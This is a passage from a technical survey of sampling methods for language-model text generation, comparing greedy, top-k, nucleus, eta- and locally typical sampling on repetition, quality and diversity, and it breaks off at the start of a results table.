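Greedy decoding looped in about 3,680 of 5,000 texts, while pure sampling looped in 11. Many researchers at the time combined top-k sampling with a temperature of 0.7, which made loops eleven times as common as with top-k sampling alone. Chen and Wang's later tests also found that a low temperature contributed more to looping than truncation did.

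Greedy decoding loops much less often in some newer models. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, ran several commercial models at temperature 0 with a limit of 7,168 tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never reached the limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it in about 12% of its responses, partly because it wrote longer responses and partly because it occasionally looped.

In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) tested whether more training data would solve the problem of repetition. They generated 1,000 stories at each of several values of k, using the smallest GPT-2 and the story model from Fan and colleagues. At k = 10, different words made up 42.4% of the words in the Fan model's stories, compared with 60.0% in human stories. GPT-2 was almost as repetitive at the same k, although it had trained on 45 times as much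 data. Both models approached the human figure as k grew towards the full vocabulary, so they had learned how much people repeat themselves, and the small k was causing the extra repetition. However, the stories also became less similar to their prompts as k increased.

### Too predictable or too surprising

Holtzman and colleagues used the perplexity figures to argue against both extremes. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, so its tokens had a typical probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.08 for human text. Beam search found continuations far more probable than human text, so its output was dull because the most probable text was repetitive, not because the search failed to find it.

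They suggested this follows from how people communicate. Speakers avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps moving from predictable words to less predictable, more informative ones. If so, larger models trained on the same next-token objective would be unlikely to solve the problem. The commercial models in *LatentMD* are not a clean test of this, because they have also gone through post-training.

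Pure sampling had the opposite fault, with a perplexity of 22.73 compared with 12.38 for human text. If GPT-2's probabilities had matched human writing exactly, the two values would have been about equal, because the model's samples would have been statistically indistinguishable from human text. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that pure sampling selected too many unlikely tokens, which created contexts that the model continued badly. In a news story about stranded whales, for example, it produced the name of a nonexistent animal, the "umidauda".

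"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes incoherence in sampled text to the distribution's unreliable tail, the many unlikely tokens whose combined probability is too high. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 lowered perplexity to 13.13, close to that of human text, and the output rarely fell into loops.

The evidence against the tail was indirect. Removing it improved the text, but the researchers did not insert individual tail tokens and measure their effect on the text that followed, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from the unsuitable tokens themselves and how much from their effect on later text.

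### HUSE and its problem with truncation

The comparison also used HUSE, the score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, based this score on a game in which a judge guesses whether a text came from a person or a model, with both equally likely. The best strategy is to answer "person" whenever the text is more probable under the human distribution than under the model's, so a perfect judge needs only those two probabilities.

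The model's probability is easy to compute. Nobody knows the human one, so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each text was, from 1 to 5, and used the average as a substitute. For Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the comments occurred. Each text then becomes a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its log-probability divided by its length. A classifier guesses the origin of each point from the points nearest to it, and

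HUSE = 2 × the classifier's error rate.

A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right. The second coordinate detects a lack of diversity, which human raters miss. In a test on chat replies, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the score based on ratings alone from 0.56 to 0.92, but HUSE fell from 0.56 to 0.49 because the replies had become less varied.

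Truncation breaks this method because a text has probability zero if even one of its tokens lies outside the candidate set. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 excludes about 4% of the tokens people wrote, averaged over five open models. If such tokens occurred independently, a 200-token human text would have about one chance in 3,500 of containing none. Almost every human text would have probability zero, while every generated text would have a positive probability, so the classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, however much people liked the generated text.

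Holtzman and colleagues instead mixed in 10% of the original distribution, which gives every token a nonzero probability but also allows some tokens from the tail into the generated texts. With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling discards at most 5% of the probability, so the mixture picks a discarded token at most 0.5% of the time, or up to once per 200-token text on average. The raters may therefore have seen slightly worse text than nucleus sampling normally produces.

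### How strong the case for nucleus sampling was

Nucleus sampling had the highest HUSE score, 0.97, but top-k sampling with k = 640 reached 0.94. Raters judged 200 generated texts per method. If the classifier compared these with 200 human texts, the standard error of a score near 1 is about 0.05, larger than the 0.03 gap. The two methods were also close on the other measures, with the same Self-BLEU and loops in 18 (nucleus) and 14 (top-k) of 5,000 texts.

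Holtzman and colleagues still preferred nucleus sampling because a large fixed k admits unsuitable tokens where the distribution is peaked. They reported that the probability of text generated with a high k often varied widely, which they took as a sign of incoherence. They also noted that practitioners rarely used k above 100, which was a fair criticism of common practice, since k = 40 scored only 0.19. But the experiment supports light truncation at T = 1 better than it supports the nucleus rule in particular. Even the benefit of truncation depends on the model and task. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found that truncation didn't improve accuracy at T = 0.7 or 1.0 in models that cope well with higher temperatures.

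All the figures come from one model and from texts of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The raters judged how typical a text was, which is related to coherence but different from it. Even within this length, the published nucleus sample drifted from stranded whales to birds. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) describes the same fault in longer stories, based on the researchers' own reading. Stories from nucleus sampling were vivid and fun to read but often had too many topics or switched suddenly between them. Top-k sampling with k = 40 was much more erratic. Some of its stories stayed on topic for several paragraphs but were dull, while others were unintelligible. The researchers preferred nucleus sampling overall.

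### The model as a smoothed distribution

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offered an explanation of where the bad tail tokens come from. Training measures a model by its log loss, which becomes infinite if the model gives probability zero to a token that then occurs. A model therefore does better if it puts a little probability on everything, including tokens that could never follow. They described the result as a mixture:

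P(v) = λ · P\*(v) + (1 − λ) · Q(v).

P\* is the true distribution of human text, Q is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, and λ is close to 1. Truncation should undo the smoothing by keeping the tokens that have nonzero probability under P\* and discarding those whose probability comes entirely from Q.

They illustrated the danger with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text. Its output was locally coherent without smoothing. With uniform smoothing, it collapsed into a jumble of unrelated words as soon as it picked a word that had never followed the previous four. The new four-word context didn't occur in the training text, so the model had only the uniform distribution to sample from. Neural models can generalise to new contexts, so they shouldn't fail as abruptly, but the example shows how one bad choice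 can spoil all the later ones.

The theory limits how probable a bad token can be. If Q is uniform, λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a token that is impossible under P\* has a probability of at most 0.2/50,257, or about 0.000004. Hewitt and colleagues drew two principles from their model. A sampler should never discard a token with a substantial probability, and where every token has a low probability, it should discard only those whose probability is low relative to the rest. The second principle depends on what they called their most tenuous assumption, that smoothing is weaker where the distribution is flatter.

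Nucleus sampling violates the first principle. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a nucleus with p = 0.95 excludes every other next token. At this setting, nucleus sampling can discard a token with a probability of nearly 5%, thousands of times higher than the limit in the example above.

### Eta-sampling

The simplest alternative is epsilon-sampling, which keeps every token with a probability above a fixed threshold ε, such as 0.0009. It fails when many continuations are equally good. If 2,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.0005, all of them fall below the threshold. Eta-sampling, the method that Hewitt and colleagues recommended, lowers the threshold where the distribution is flat:

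η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h)).

Here h is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and exp(−h) is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. For the 2,000 tokens, exp(−h) is 0.0005 and √ε is 0.03, so the threshold falls to their product, 0.000015, and all the tokens stay. For a peaked distribution, the fixed threshold of 0.0009 applies.

This can also let the text escape a loop. In the earlier worked example, a nucleus with p = 0.95 kept only the token that continued the loop. Eta-sampling with ε = 0.0009 also keeps the twenty alternatives, which have a probability of 0.001 each. But once further repetition lowers each alternative's probability below 0.0009, eta-sampling removes them too, and the text can no longer escape.

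To test this, Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. They chose each method's settings by MAUVE score on ordinary text, then generated five completions of each prompt and counted how many kept repeating.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
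| Epsilon | 28% | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Eta | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

Both threshold methods escaped repetition much more often than nucleus sampling. But the test started with text that was already repeating, so it doesn't show how often each method would start repeating. With GPT-2 Large on ordinary web text, the MAUVE scores were almost identical, at 0.932 for nucleus sampling and 0.935 for eta-sampling.

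Keeping more tokens can let in unsuitable ones. When a prompt listed countries with their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct capital for the next country. Epsilon- and eta-sampling also allowed other continuations, which didn't fit the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledged that nucleus sampling may be better for answering questions.

### Judging the end of a long document

Hewitt and colleagues also addressed the length problem in the earlier experiments. They generated documents of at least 900 tokens with GPT-2 Large but showed crowd workers only the first 35 tokens and two possible 70-token endings, so the workers did not have to keep the whole text in mind. The workers chose the ending that could more reasonably come from the same document.

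In the larger of two studies, workers preferred eta-sampling to nucleus sampling 159 times to 118, with 17 ties, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The smaller study, with 100 judgments per pair, also included real endings. Workers preferred the real endings to nucleus endings by only 56 to 43, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The test barely distinguished GPT-2 from human writers, so it is a weak measure of coherence. It also leaves out the middle of the document, so a text could contradict itself for several paragraphs and still do well by returning to its topic.

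### Whether the tail is really to blame

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a probability threshold can exclude every impossible token, provided the model doesn't underestimate any token's probability too much. Suppose the model's probabilities are never more than 10% below the true ones. Even if a single impossible token receives all the missing probability, it has a probability of at most 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 removes every impossible token.

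The proof gives a reason why truncation can work, but it doesn't justify the thresholds people use. A threshold of 0.0009 would give the same guarantee only if the model underestimated no token by more than 0.09%, which is hardly realistic. A threshold of 0.1 would remove most good continuations wherever the distribution is flat.

Finlayson and colleagues also identified a source of error unrelated to hedging. GPT-2 Large computes its 50,257 logits from only 1,280 internal numbers, so it can't set them all independently. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, can make a bad token more probable than a good one, and then no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. Their experimental sampler uses the structure of the model's output layer to identify some of these cases. In pilot tests it did better than threshold methods, but only when decoding was close to greedy.

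More recent measurements cast doubt on the claim that tail tokens are too probable in total. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia text through five models, including GPT-2 XL, and compared the probability that truncation removed with the share of human tokens it excluded. If the tail were too probable, people would use its tokens less often than the models predict. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removed about 8% of the probability and excluded 8.8% of the human tokens. With p = 0.95, the figures were 4% and 4.7%. Eta-sampling excluded 5.3% of the human tokens while keeping about as many candidate tokens on average as nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

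People therefore chose tail tokens about as often as the models predicted. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that the predictions for individual tokens could still be wrong, so a model could pick rare words at the right rate but pick the wrong ones. The measurements also used human text as the context, while a model that samples freely continues from its own earlier mistakes. The incoherence of pure sampling may therefore depend more on which rare tokens the model picks, and how it continues after them, than on how many it picks.

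## Comparisons of sampling methods at equal diversity

Every sampling method has a setting that trades quality against diversity. Raising T, k or p makes texts more varied but usually worse, so comparing two methods at one setting each may only show that one setting allowed less diversity than the other. In the six-token example, top-k sampling with k = 3 leaves a distribution with an entropy of 1.02, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 leaves one with 1.26. If readers preferred the top-k text, the reason could be its lower entropy rather than the top-k rule. It would be fairer to compare nucleus sampling at this setting with temperature sampling at T = 0.64, which also gives an entropy of 1.26.

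Researchers can compare methods at equal diversity by running each one at many settings and plotting quality against diversity. This gives a curve for each method, and the better method produces better text at the same diversity. The first results for nucleus sampling suggested that the choice of settings matters, because top-k sampling had a far lower HUSE score than nucleus sampling when k was 40 but scored nearly as high when k was 640.

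### Three methods on one curve

Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Gigaword, a collection of news text, for *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave the model the first ten tokens of a news passage, had it write the rest, and kept completions of 40 to 50 tokens. For each setting, they used BLEU over 10,000 texts to measure quality as overlap with real news text and lack of diversity as overlap among the generated texts (Self-BLEU).

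Nadeem and colleagues also asked 602 crowd workers to rate how likely each text was to appear in a news article, on a scale from 0 to 5. Workers rated 200 texts per setting, and each text received 25 ratings. Nadeem and colleagues averaged only the 20 slowest ratings for each text, because quick ratings looked less reliable.

At equal diversity, top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling had about the same quality, by both BLEU and human rating. Combining two methods didn't improve the tradeoff between quality and diversity. Top-k with k = 500 and T = 0.8 performed very close to k = 30 alone, so adding a temperature only moved top-k along the same tradeoff curve.

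### What the methods have in common

Nadeem and colleagues looked for an explanation in the mathematics and proved that all three methods share three properties, provided T is below 1. They lower the entropy of the distribution. They never make a less probable token overtake a more probable one. They also preserve what the paper calls the slope: for any three remaining tokens a, b and c with different probabilities, the ratio

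(log P(a) − log P(b)) / (log P(b) − log P(c))

stays the same. In the six-token example, the gap in log-probability is 0.47 between A and B and 0.51 between B and C. Truncation leaves both gaps unchanged and T = 0.5 doubles both, so their ratio is always 0.92.

To find out which properties matter, they built five new samplers. Three break a property and two keep them all.

| Sampler | What it does at each step | Property broken | Quality at equal diversity |
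|---|---|---|---|
| Target entropy | Adjusts T until the entropy equals a fixed value | Lower entropy | Much worse |
| Noised top-k | Mixes sorted random noise into the top-k probabilities | Slope | Worse |
| Random mask | Discards random tokens, but never the most probable one | Order | About equal |
| Random top-k | Draws a new k | None | About equal |
| Max entropy | Lowers T only if the entropy exceeds a limit | None | About equal |

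Target entropy sampling failed badly because it adds randomness where the model is confident. With a target of 2.75 nats, it makes every choice as uncertain as one among about 16 equally likely tokens, even in the middle of a name. One news text generated this way contained the phrase "instal specialization with nominations of fritz".

Noised top-k sampling did worse even with little noise. In one published example, a text that had Steven Spielberg departing from the Nobel Peace Prize, the noise had a weight of 0.5%, enough to put a token drawn from the noise into about one text in five. This doesn't prove that the slope itself matters, because noised top-k can break the entropy property too. Where the model is nearly certain, even a little noise can raise the entropy above its original value. Both failures are consistent with a simpler rule, that a sampler shouldn't make unlikely tokens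 more probable where the model is confident.

The random mask results show that a sampler does not have to preserve the probability ranking of all tokens, but quality fell sharply when the mask could also remove the most probable token.

Any rule that only cuts off the tail, including epsilon- and eta-sampling, has all three properties. This is consistent with the nearly identical MAUVE scores of eta- and nucleus sampling on ordinary web text. Nadeem and colleagues cautioned that their evidence was empirical and that some undiscovered property might lead to a much better sampler.

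### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, treated the choice of a method as a problem with two goals. They scored a method by

G = Q + λH,

where Q is the average human rating of its texts and H is the entropy of the distribution over whole continuations. The weight λ depends on the task. It is high for conversation, where a chatbot that answers "I don't know" every time is useless, and close to zero for translation.

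Zhang and colleagues first tested whether people prefer the texts to which a model assigns the highest probability. GPT-2 Large continued news openings by 30 tokens, and crowd workers rated 100 continuations from across the range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers called the likelihood trap.

For a text of 30 tokens, a log-probability of −58 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.14. Human web text had a typical token probability of 0.08 in the GPT-2 experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, so the best-rated continuations seem to have been somewhat more predictable than human writing. One article began with the Atlanta Falcons' winning start to the 2015 season. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 sensibly went on to discuss a player. Another, at −14, copied the opening sentence, and its typical token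 probability of 0.63 was close to that of greedy text. The turning point is approximate because it comes from 100 texts.

### Sampling whole texts

If probable texts are good up to a point, a sampler could favor them directly. Ordinary temperature sampling doesn't quite do this, because it adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose a text can start with A or B, each with probability 0.5. A leads to two texts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with probability 0.25 each. Temperature sampling chooses A and B equally often at any temperature. Squaring the probabilities of the four texts and rescaling them gives A a probability of 0.58, because the most probable text starts with A.

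Zhang and colleagues' selective sampling draws complete texts from the unmodified model and rejects most of them. It discards any text whose probability exceeds a cutoff α, set at the turning point, and accepts a text x below the cutoff with probability

(P(x)/α)^(1/T − 1).

At T = 0.5, the sampler accepts a text whose probability is a tenth of the cutoff one time in ten. This produces the desired distribution without listing every possible text.

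Selective sampling nevertheless did worse than every other method they tested, and they identified two likely reasons. First, a single cutoff didn't suit all prompts, because it removed almost nothing for some and nearly half the texts for others. Second, people seem to care about more than a text's total probability. When raters compared texts of equal total probability, they preferred those sampled at T = 0.7 to those from pure sampling. A text can reach the same total with moderately probable tokens throughout or with a few very improbable ones, and token-by-token methods favor moderately probable tokens.

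### Where nucleus sampling led

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested temperature, top-k, nucleus and selective sampling at five settings each. At every setting they generated ten continuations for each of 48 prompts, for a total of nearly 10,000 texts. Workers who had passed a qualification test saw five continuations of the same prompt together and rated each from "terrible" to "high quality". The researchers converted these ratings into more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons, because workers agreed more on which of two texts was better than on absolute ratings.

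Pure sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest quality. Over a wide range of entropies, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling produced text of about equal quality. They differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k, then temperature. Raters agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But when the researchers submitted the same 150 tasks at midnight and again at noon, both groups of raters preferred nucleus sampling.

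The lead at low entropy may not hold for longer texts, because loops are most common at low entropy and have little room to develop in 30 tokens.

Nadeem and colleagues described the results of the two studies as similar, and they were similar over most of the diversity range. The results differ at low diversity, where only Zhang and colleagues found that one method was clearly best. This could be because the studies measured diversity differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the continuations of one prompt vary, which drops to zero under greedy decoding. Nadeem and colleagues compared continuations of different prompts, which vary even under greedy decoding because the prompts do. Their measure therefore shows smaller differences between settings close to greedy decoding.

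The ratings may also have contributed, since side-by-side comparisons can detect smaller differences than absolute scores. The models also differed, and a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on news and then used to generate news might make fewer mistakes for truncation to remove than a general model. Neither group tried the other's model or measures, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Larger models and longer texts

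*Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Seven models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 and Falcon 2, continued 5,261 openings from news, Wikipedia and books by 256 tokens each. The experiment produced 2.2 million texts, including those from beam search and contrastive search, which penalizes tokens too similar to the preceding text.

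Their diversity score multiplies the shares of distinct 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams in a text, so it measures repetition within a text, whereas the 2020 studies measured variety between texts. Their "coherence" score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens under another model, OPT-2.7B, so it has the same weaknesses as perplexity. Beam search, whose output was repetitive, scored best on this measure.

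The published averages include several pairs of settings with similar diversity:

| Setting | Diversity | MAUVE | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.83 | −1.70 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 | −1.66 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.86 | −1.78 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 | −1.90 |
| T = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −2.48 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −2.21 |
| Human text | 0.93 | 1.00 | −2.74 |

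Within each pair, the MAUVE scores differ by less than 0.02. Comparing only the best setting of each method would make top-k sampling look worse, because it never scored above 0.86 while the other two passed 0.90. But Garces Arias and colleagues didn't test any k above 50, and at k = 50 diversity was still only 0.80. Llama 3.1 also did unusually badly at high k, which lowered the average.

At a low diversity of 0.50, interpolating between the tested settings gives MAUVE scores of about 0.75 for nucleus sampling, 0.73 for top-k and 0.71 for temperature. This order matches Zhang and colleagues' result, but the gaps are small, and the temperature estimate is crude because it is interpolated across the wide interval between T = 0.5 and T = 0.7.

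The human evaluation was much smaller. Five native speakers ranked 39 continuations of a single prompt for each type of text. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, used with Mistral 7B, was among the top five for all three types, and top-k with k = 50 was among the top five for two. The automatic diversity score barely correlated with the human rankings.

Even with good measures, there may be no overall winner. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) compared 354 combinations of model and setting on coherence, diversity and perplexity. They counted one combination as better than another on a prompt only if it was no worse on any of the three measures. Coherence and diversity often favour different combinations, so many pairs have no winner. A standard statistical model still ranked all the combinations, but in an analysis that allowed for undecided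 pairs, the top five from that ranking could not be ranked against one another.

### Sameness between answers

None of these experiments tested post-trained assistants. Users of these assistants are more likely to notice similarities between separate answers than repetition within a single answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 50 times each, at T = 1 with p = 0.9. They converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical in direction. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models' answers were between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same answer when asked for the motto of a social media page about success and wealth.

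Min-p sampling at T = 2 helped only a little. Fewer pairs exceeded 0.9, but 81% still exceeded 0.7 and 61% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that better decoding was only part of the solution and that training had to help preserve diversity. They overstate how permissive the ordinary setting is when they call it "maximally aggressive sampling", since p = 0.9 still discards the tail.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request naturally share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. From the original answers, they selected pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs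 had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original analysis exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from the original models, 90% compared it to a river. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, the share was 81%, although some answers offered several metaphors. The answers are strongly concentrated on one metaphor, but nobody knows how much more so than those of human writers, who have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

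### Variety of wording and variety of ideas

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compared GPT-4o with people. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, excluding anyone who seemed to have consulted outside sources, and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions. To avoid measuring wording, they classified each idea by its fitness goal, the psychological need it served and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. To show how vector similarity can mislead, they noted that two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by the model, scored 0.71.

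The human ideas covered 209 combinations, while GPT-4o's covered 89 at T = 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased this to 97, closing about 7% of the gap. Giving each session a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, increased it to 208 at the default temperature. When Deng and colleagues also had the model draft short titles and revise them to be more different before writing out the ideas, it covered 264 combinations, more than the human group. The model could therefore produce much more variety than it did when only the temperature was raised.

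A likely reason is that a few tokens determine the idea, and post-trained models put nearly all the probability for each of them on one option. Suppose "river" has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. At T = 1.5 the alternative's probability rises to only 0.045, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would remove it. The higher temperature changes the wording more easily, because the probabilities of the tokens that determine only the wording are spread more evenly.

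Vocabulary diversity changes with the randomness of sampling. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), two measures of vocabulary diversity came reasonably close to human values at T = 1. With top-k sampling, vocabulary became more varied than in human text as k reached 1,000.

*DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) measured diversity of wording and diversity of meaning separately on 1,000 mathematics problems, using a Llama 2 model with nucleus sampling. When the temperature was raised from 1 to 1.5, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.6%, while the diversity of meaning across answers stayed at 0.72. At a temperature of 2, the n-gram diversity score rose from 1.71 to 8.30, but diversity of meaning dropped to 0.58 and accuracy to 30.2%. Mathematics leaves less room for new ideas than storytelling, so this is only indirect evidence about creative work.

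*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 answers per question at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and reports that output diversity increased with temperature. But having the model think in a mixture of languages at T = 1 produced about as much diversity as having it think in English at T = 2.

Such alternatives may matter even more for newer models. In Deng and colleagues' task, GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no temperature setting, covered 68 combinations by default and 263 with personas and revised titles. The first ideas from ten default sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories (the minimum is three, because every idea receives three category labels). The average was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

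However, changing the prompt doesn't reliably add ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The vectors spread out substantially, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

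Training can also target variety directly. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained two models with a reward for varying the genre, style, tone and names across stories written from the same prompt. Only stories that met a minimum standard of quality earned this reward. Diversity scores rose by more than 9% on average compared with alternative approaches, while overall quality was maintained.

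*Gacha Decoding* (2026) instead uses a model's ability to follow instructions to get different answers. The paper compares methods at matched quality, as the 2020 studies recommended. With 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, its method produced 7.1 times as much diversity as direct sampling. For a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, it produced several second-person stories, while all the other methods produced only third-person ones.

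## Locally typical sampling on stories and summaries

Top-k, nucleus and eta-sampling always keep the most probable token and discard the least probable ones. Locally typical sampling can discard the most probable token too. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) designed it to avoid tokens that are too predictable or too surprising, as described in *Locally Typical Sampling*.

### The argument from human communication

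They start from the premise that speakers want to convey information efficiently without being misunderstood. Speakers avoid stating the obvious, as Holtzman and colleagues had already suggested, but they also avoid words with very high surprisal, which may confuse the listener. Psycholinguists call this tendency uniform information density. Meister and colleagues concluded that each token's surprisal should be close to the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is the expected surprisal at that point. On this view, loops are dull because each copy of a phrase conveys less information than the one before.

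As evidence, they ran human text from three tasks through models trained on those tasks and subtracted the entropy of the model's prediction from each token's surprisal. The differences clustered around zero, but only the narrowness of the cluster supports the hypothesis. Because entropy is an average surprisal, the differences average zero whenever the model's probabilities match human usage, whether or not speakers avoid tokens with unusually high or low surprisal.

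Later work also qualifies the idea that information flows evenly through text. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) argues that a tendency towards an average rate doesn't fully explain how surprisal varies in human text, because some of the variation follows linguistic structure. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measured jumps in surprisal at the start of sentences in several languages. These jumps don't refute the sampling rule, because many continuations are usually possible at the start of a sentence, so entropy is high there too and the rule accepts tokens with higher surprisal.

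### From whole sequences to single tokens

Information theory has a concept for sequences with about the expected surprisal. A sequence of T symbols belongs to the typical set if

|−(1/T) · log P(sequence) − H| < ε,

where H is the entropy per symbol and ε is a small tolerance. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences of the second kind that together they have a probability of 8%, while 100 heads will practically never happen. The surprisal of 100 heads is 0.51 per flip, well below the entropy of 0.67, so the sequence isn't typical.

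The typical set isn't directly useful for generating text, because long samples from the unmodified model almost always belong to it already, and pure sampling often produces incoherent text. It also constrains only the average, so a text could make up for a very improbable grammatical error with a run of very predictable words. Meister and colleagues therefore applied the condition to every token separately:

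|−log P(v) − H| < ε,

where H is now the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position. They called texts that meet this condition throughout locally typical.

The paper's coin example shows a drawback of this change. Heads has a surprisal of 0.51 and tails 0.92, so heads is closer to the entropy of 0.67 on every flip. With a tolerance of 0.2, the only locally typical sequence is 100 heads, the sequence the example was meant to exclude. The problem is less severe in ordinary text, where the distribution changes from token to token, but a rule applied to each token separately can't detect when a text has been too predictable for too long.

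### The sampling rule

Locally typical sampling computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks all tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. Starting with the closest, it adds tokens to the candidate set until their probabilities sum to at least a threshold τ, then rescales those probabilities and draws the next token from the set. The method runs about as fast as nucleus sampling.

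The six-token distribution from the first section has an entropy of 1.53:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Distance from entropy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 3 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.37 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.78 | 4 |
| E | 0.06 | 2.81 | 1.29 | 5 |
| F | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.69 | 6 |

With τ = 0.2, the rule drops A, the most probable token, and keeps only B, so B is always chosen. With τ = 0.3, it keeps B and C. It adds A once τ exceeds 0.40, and at τ = 0.85 it keeps A to D, the same set as nucleus sampling with p = 0.85.

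The paper's formal definition differs slightly from this procedure. Among the sets whose total probability reaches τ, it selects the one with the smallest total distance. At τ = 0.5 that would be A and B, whereas the procedure also keeps C.

A high threshold τ makes the method much more like nucleus sampling. If the most probable token has a probability above 1 − τ, the other tokens together fall short of the threshold, so the method always keeps it. At τ = 0.95, the method can therefore drop the most probable token only if its probability is 5% or less, which happens only when the distribution is quite flat.

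The two methods also agree when one token has nearly all the probability. In the earlier loop example, with one token at 0.98 and twenty at 0.001, the entropy is 0.16, the likely token has a surprisal of 0.02 and the others have 6.91. The likely token conveys almost no information, but the entropy is also low, so its surprisal is by far the closest to it. That token alone meets any threshold up to 0.98, so typical sampling keeps only that token and is no better than nucleus sampling at leaving such a loop.

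### The experiments

Meister and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For stories, they fine-tuned the medium and large versions of GPT-2 on WritingPrompts, the collection of Reddit stories that Fan and colleagues had used for top-k sampling. For summaries, they fine-tuned BART, a model that turns one text into another, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

The repetition score is the share of tokens that also occur among the preceding 16, 32 or 128 tokens, averaged over the three window lengths. It counts every repeated "the" and comma, so human text scores well above zero, and the score can't separate loops from ordinary reuse of words. Five crowd workers rated each of 200 texts per method on a scale of 1 to 5, scoring stories for fluency, coherence and interestingness, and summaries for fluency and relevance.

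| Method | Stories: repetition | Stories: MAUVE | Stories: rating | Summaries: repetition | Summaries: MAUVE | Summaries: rating |
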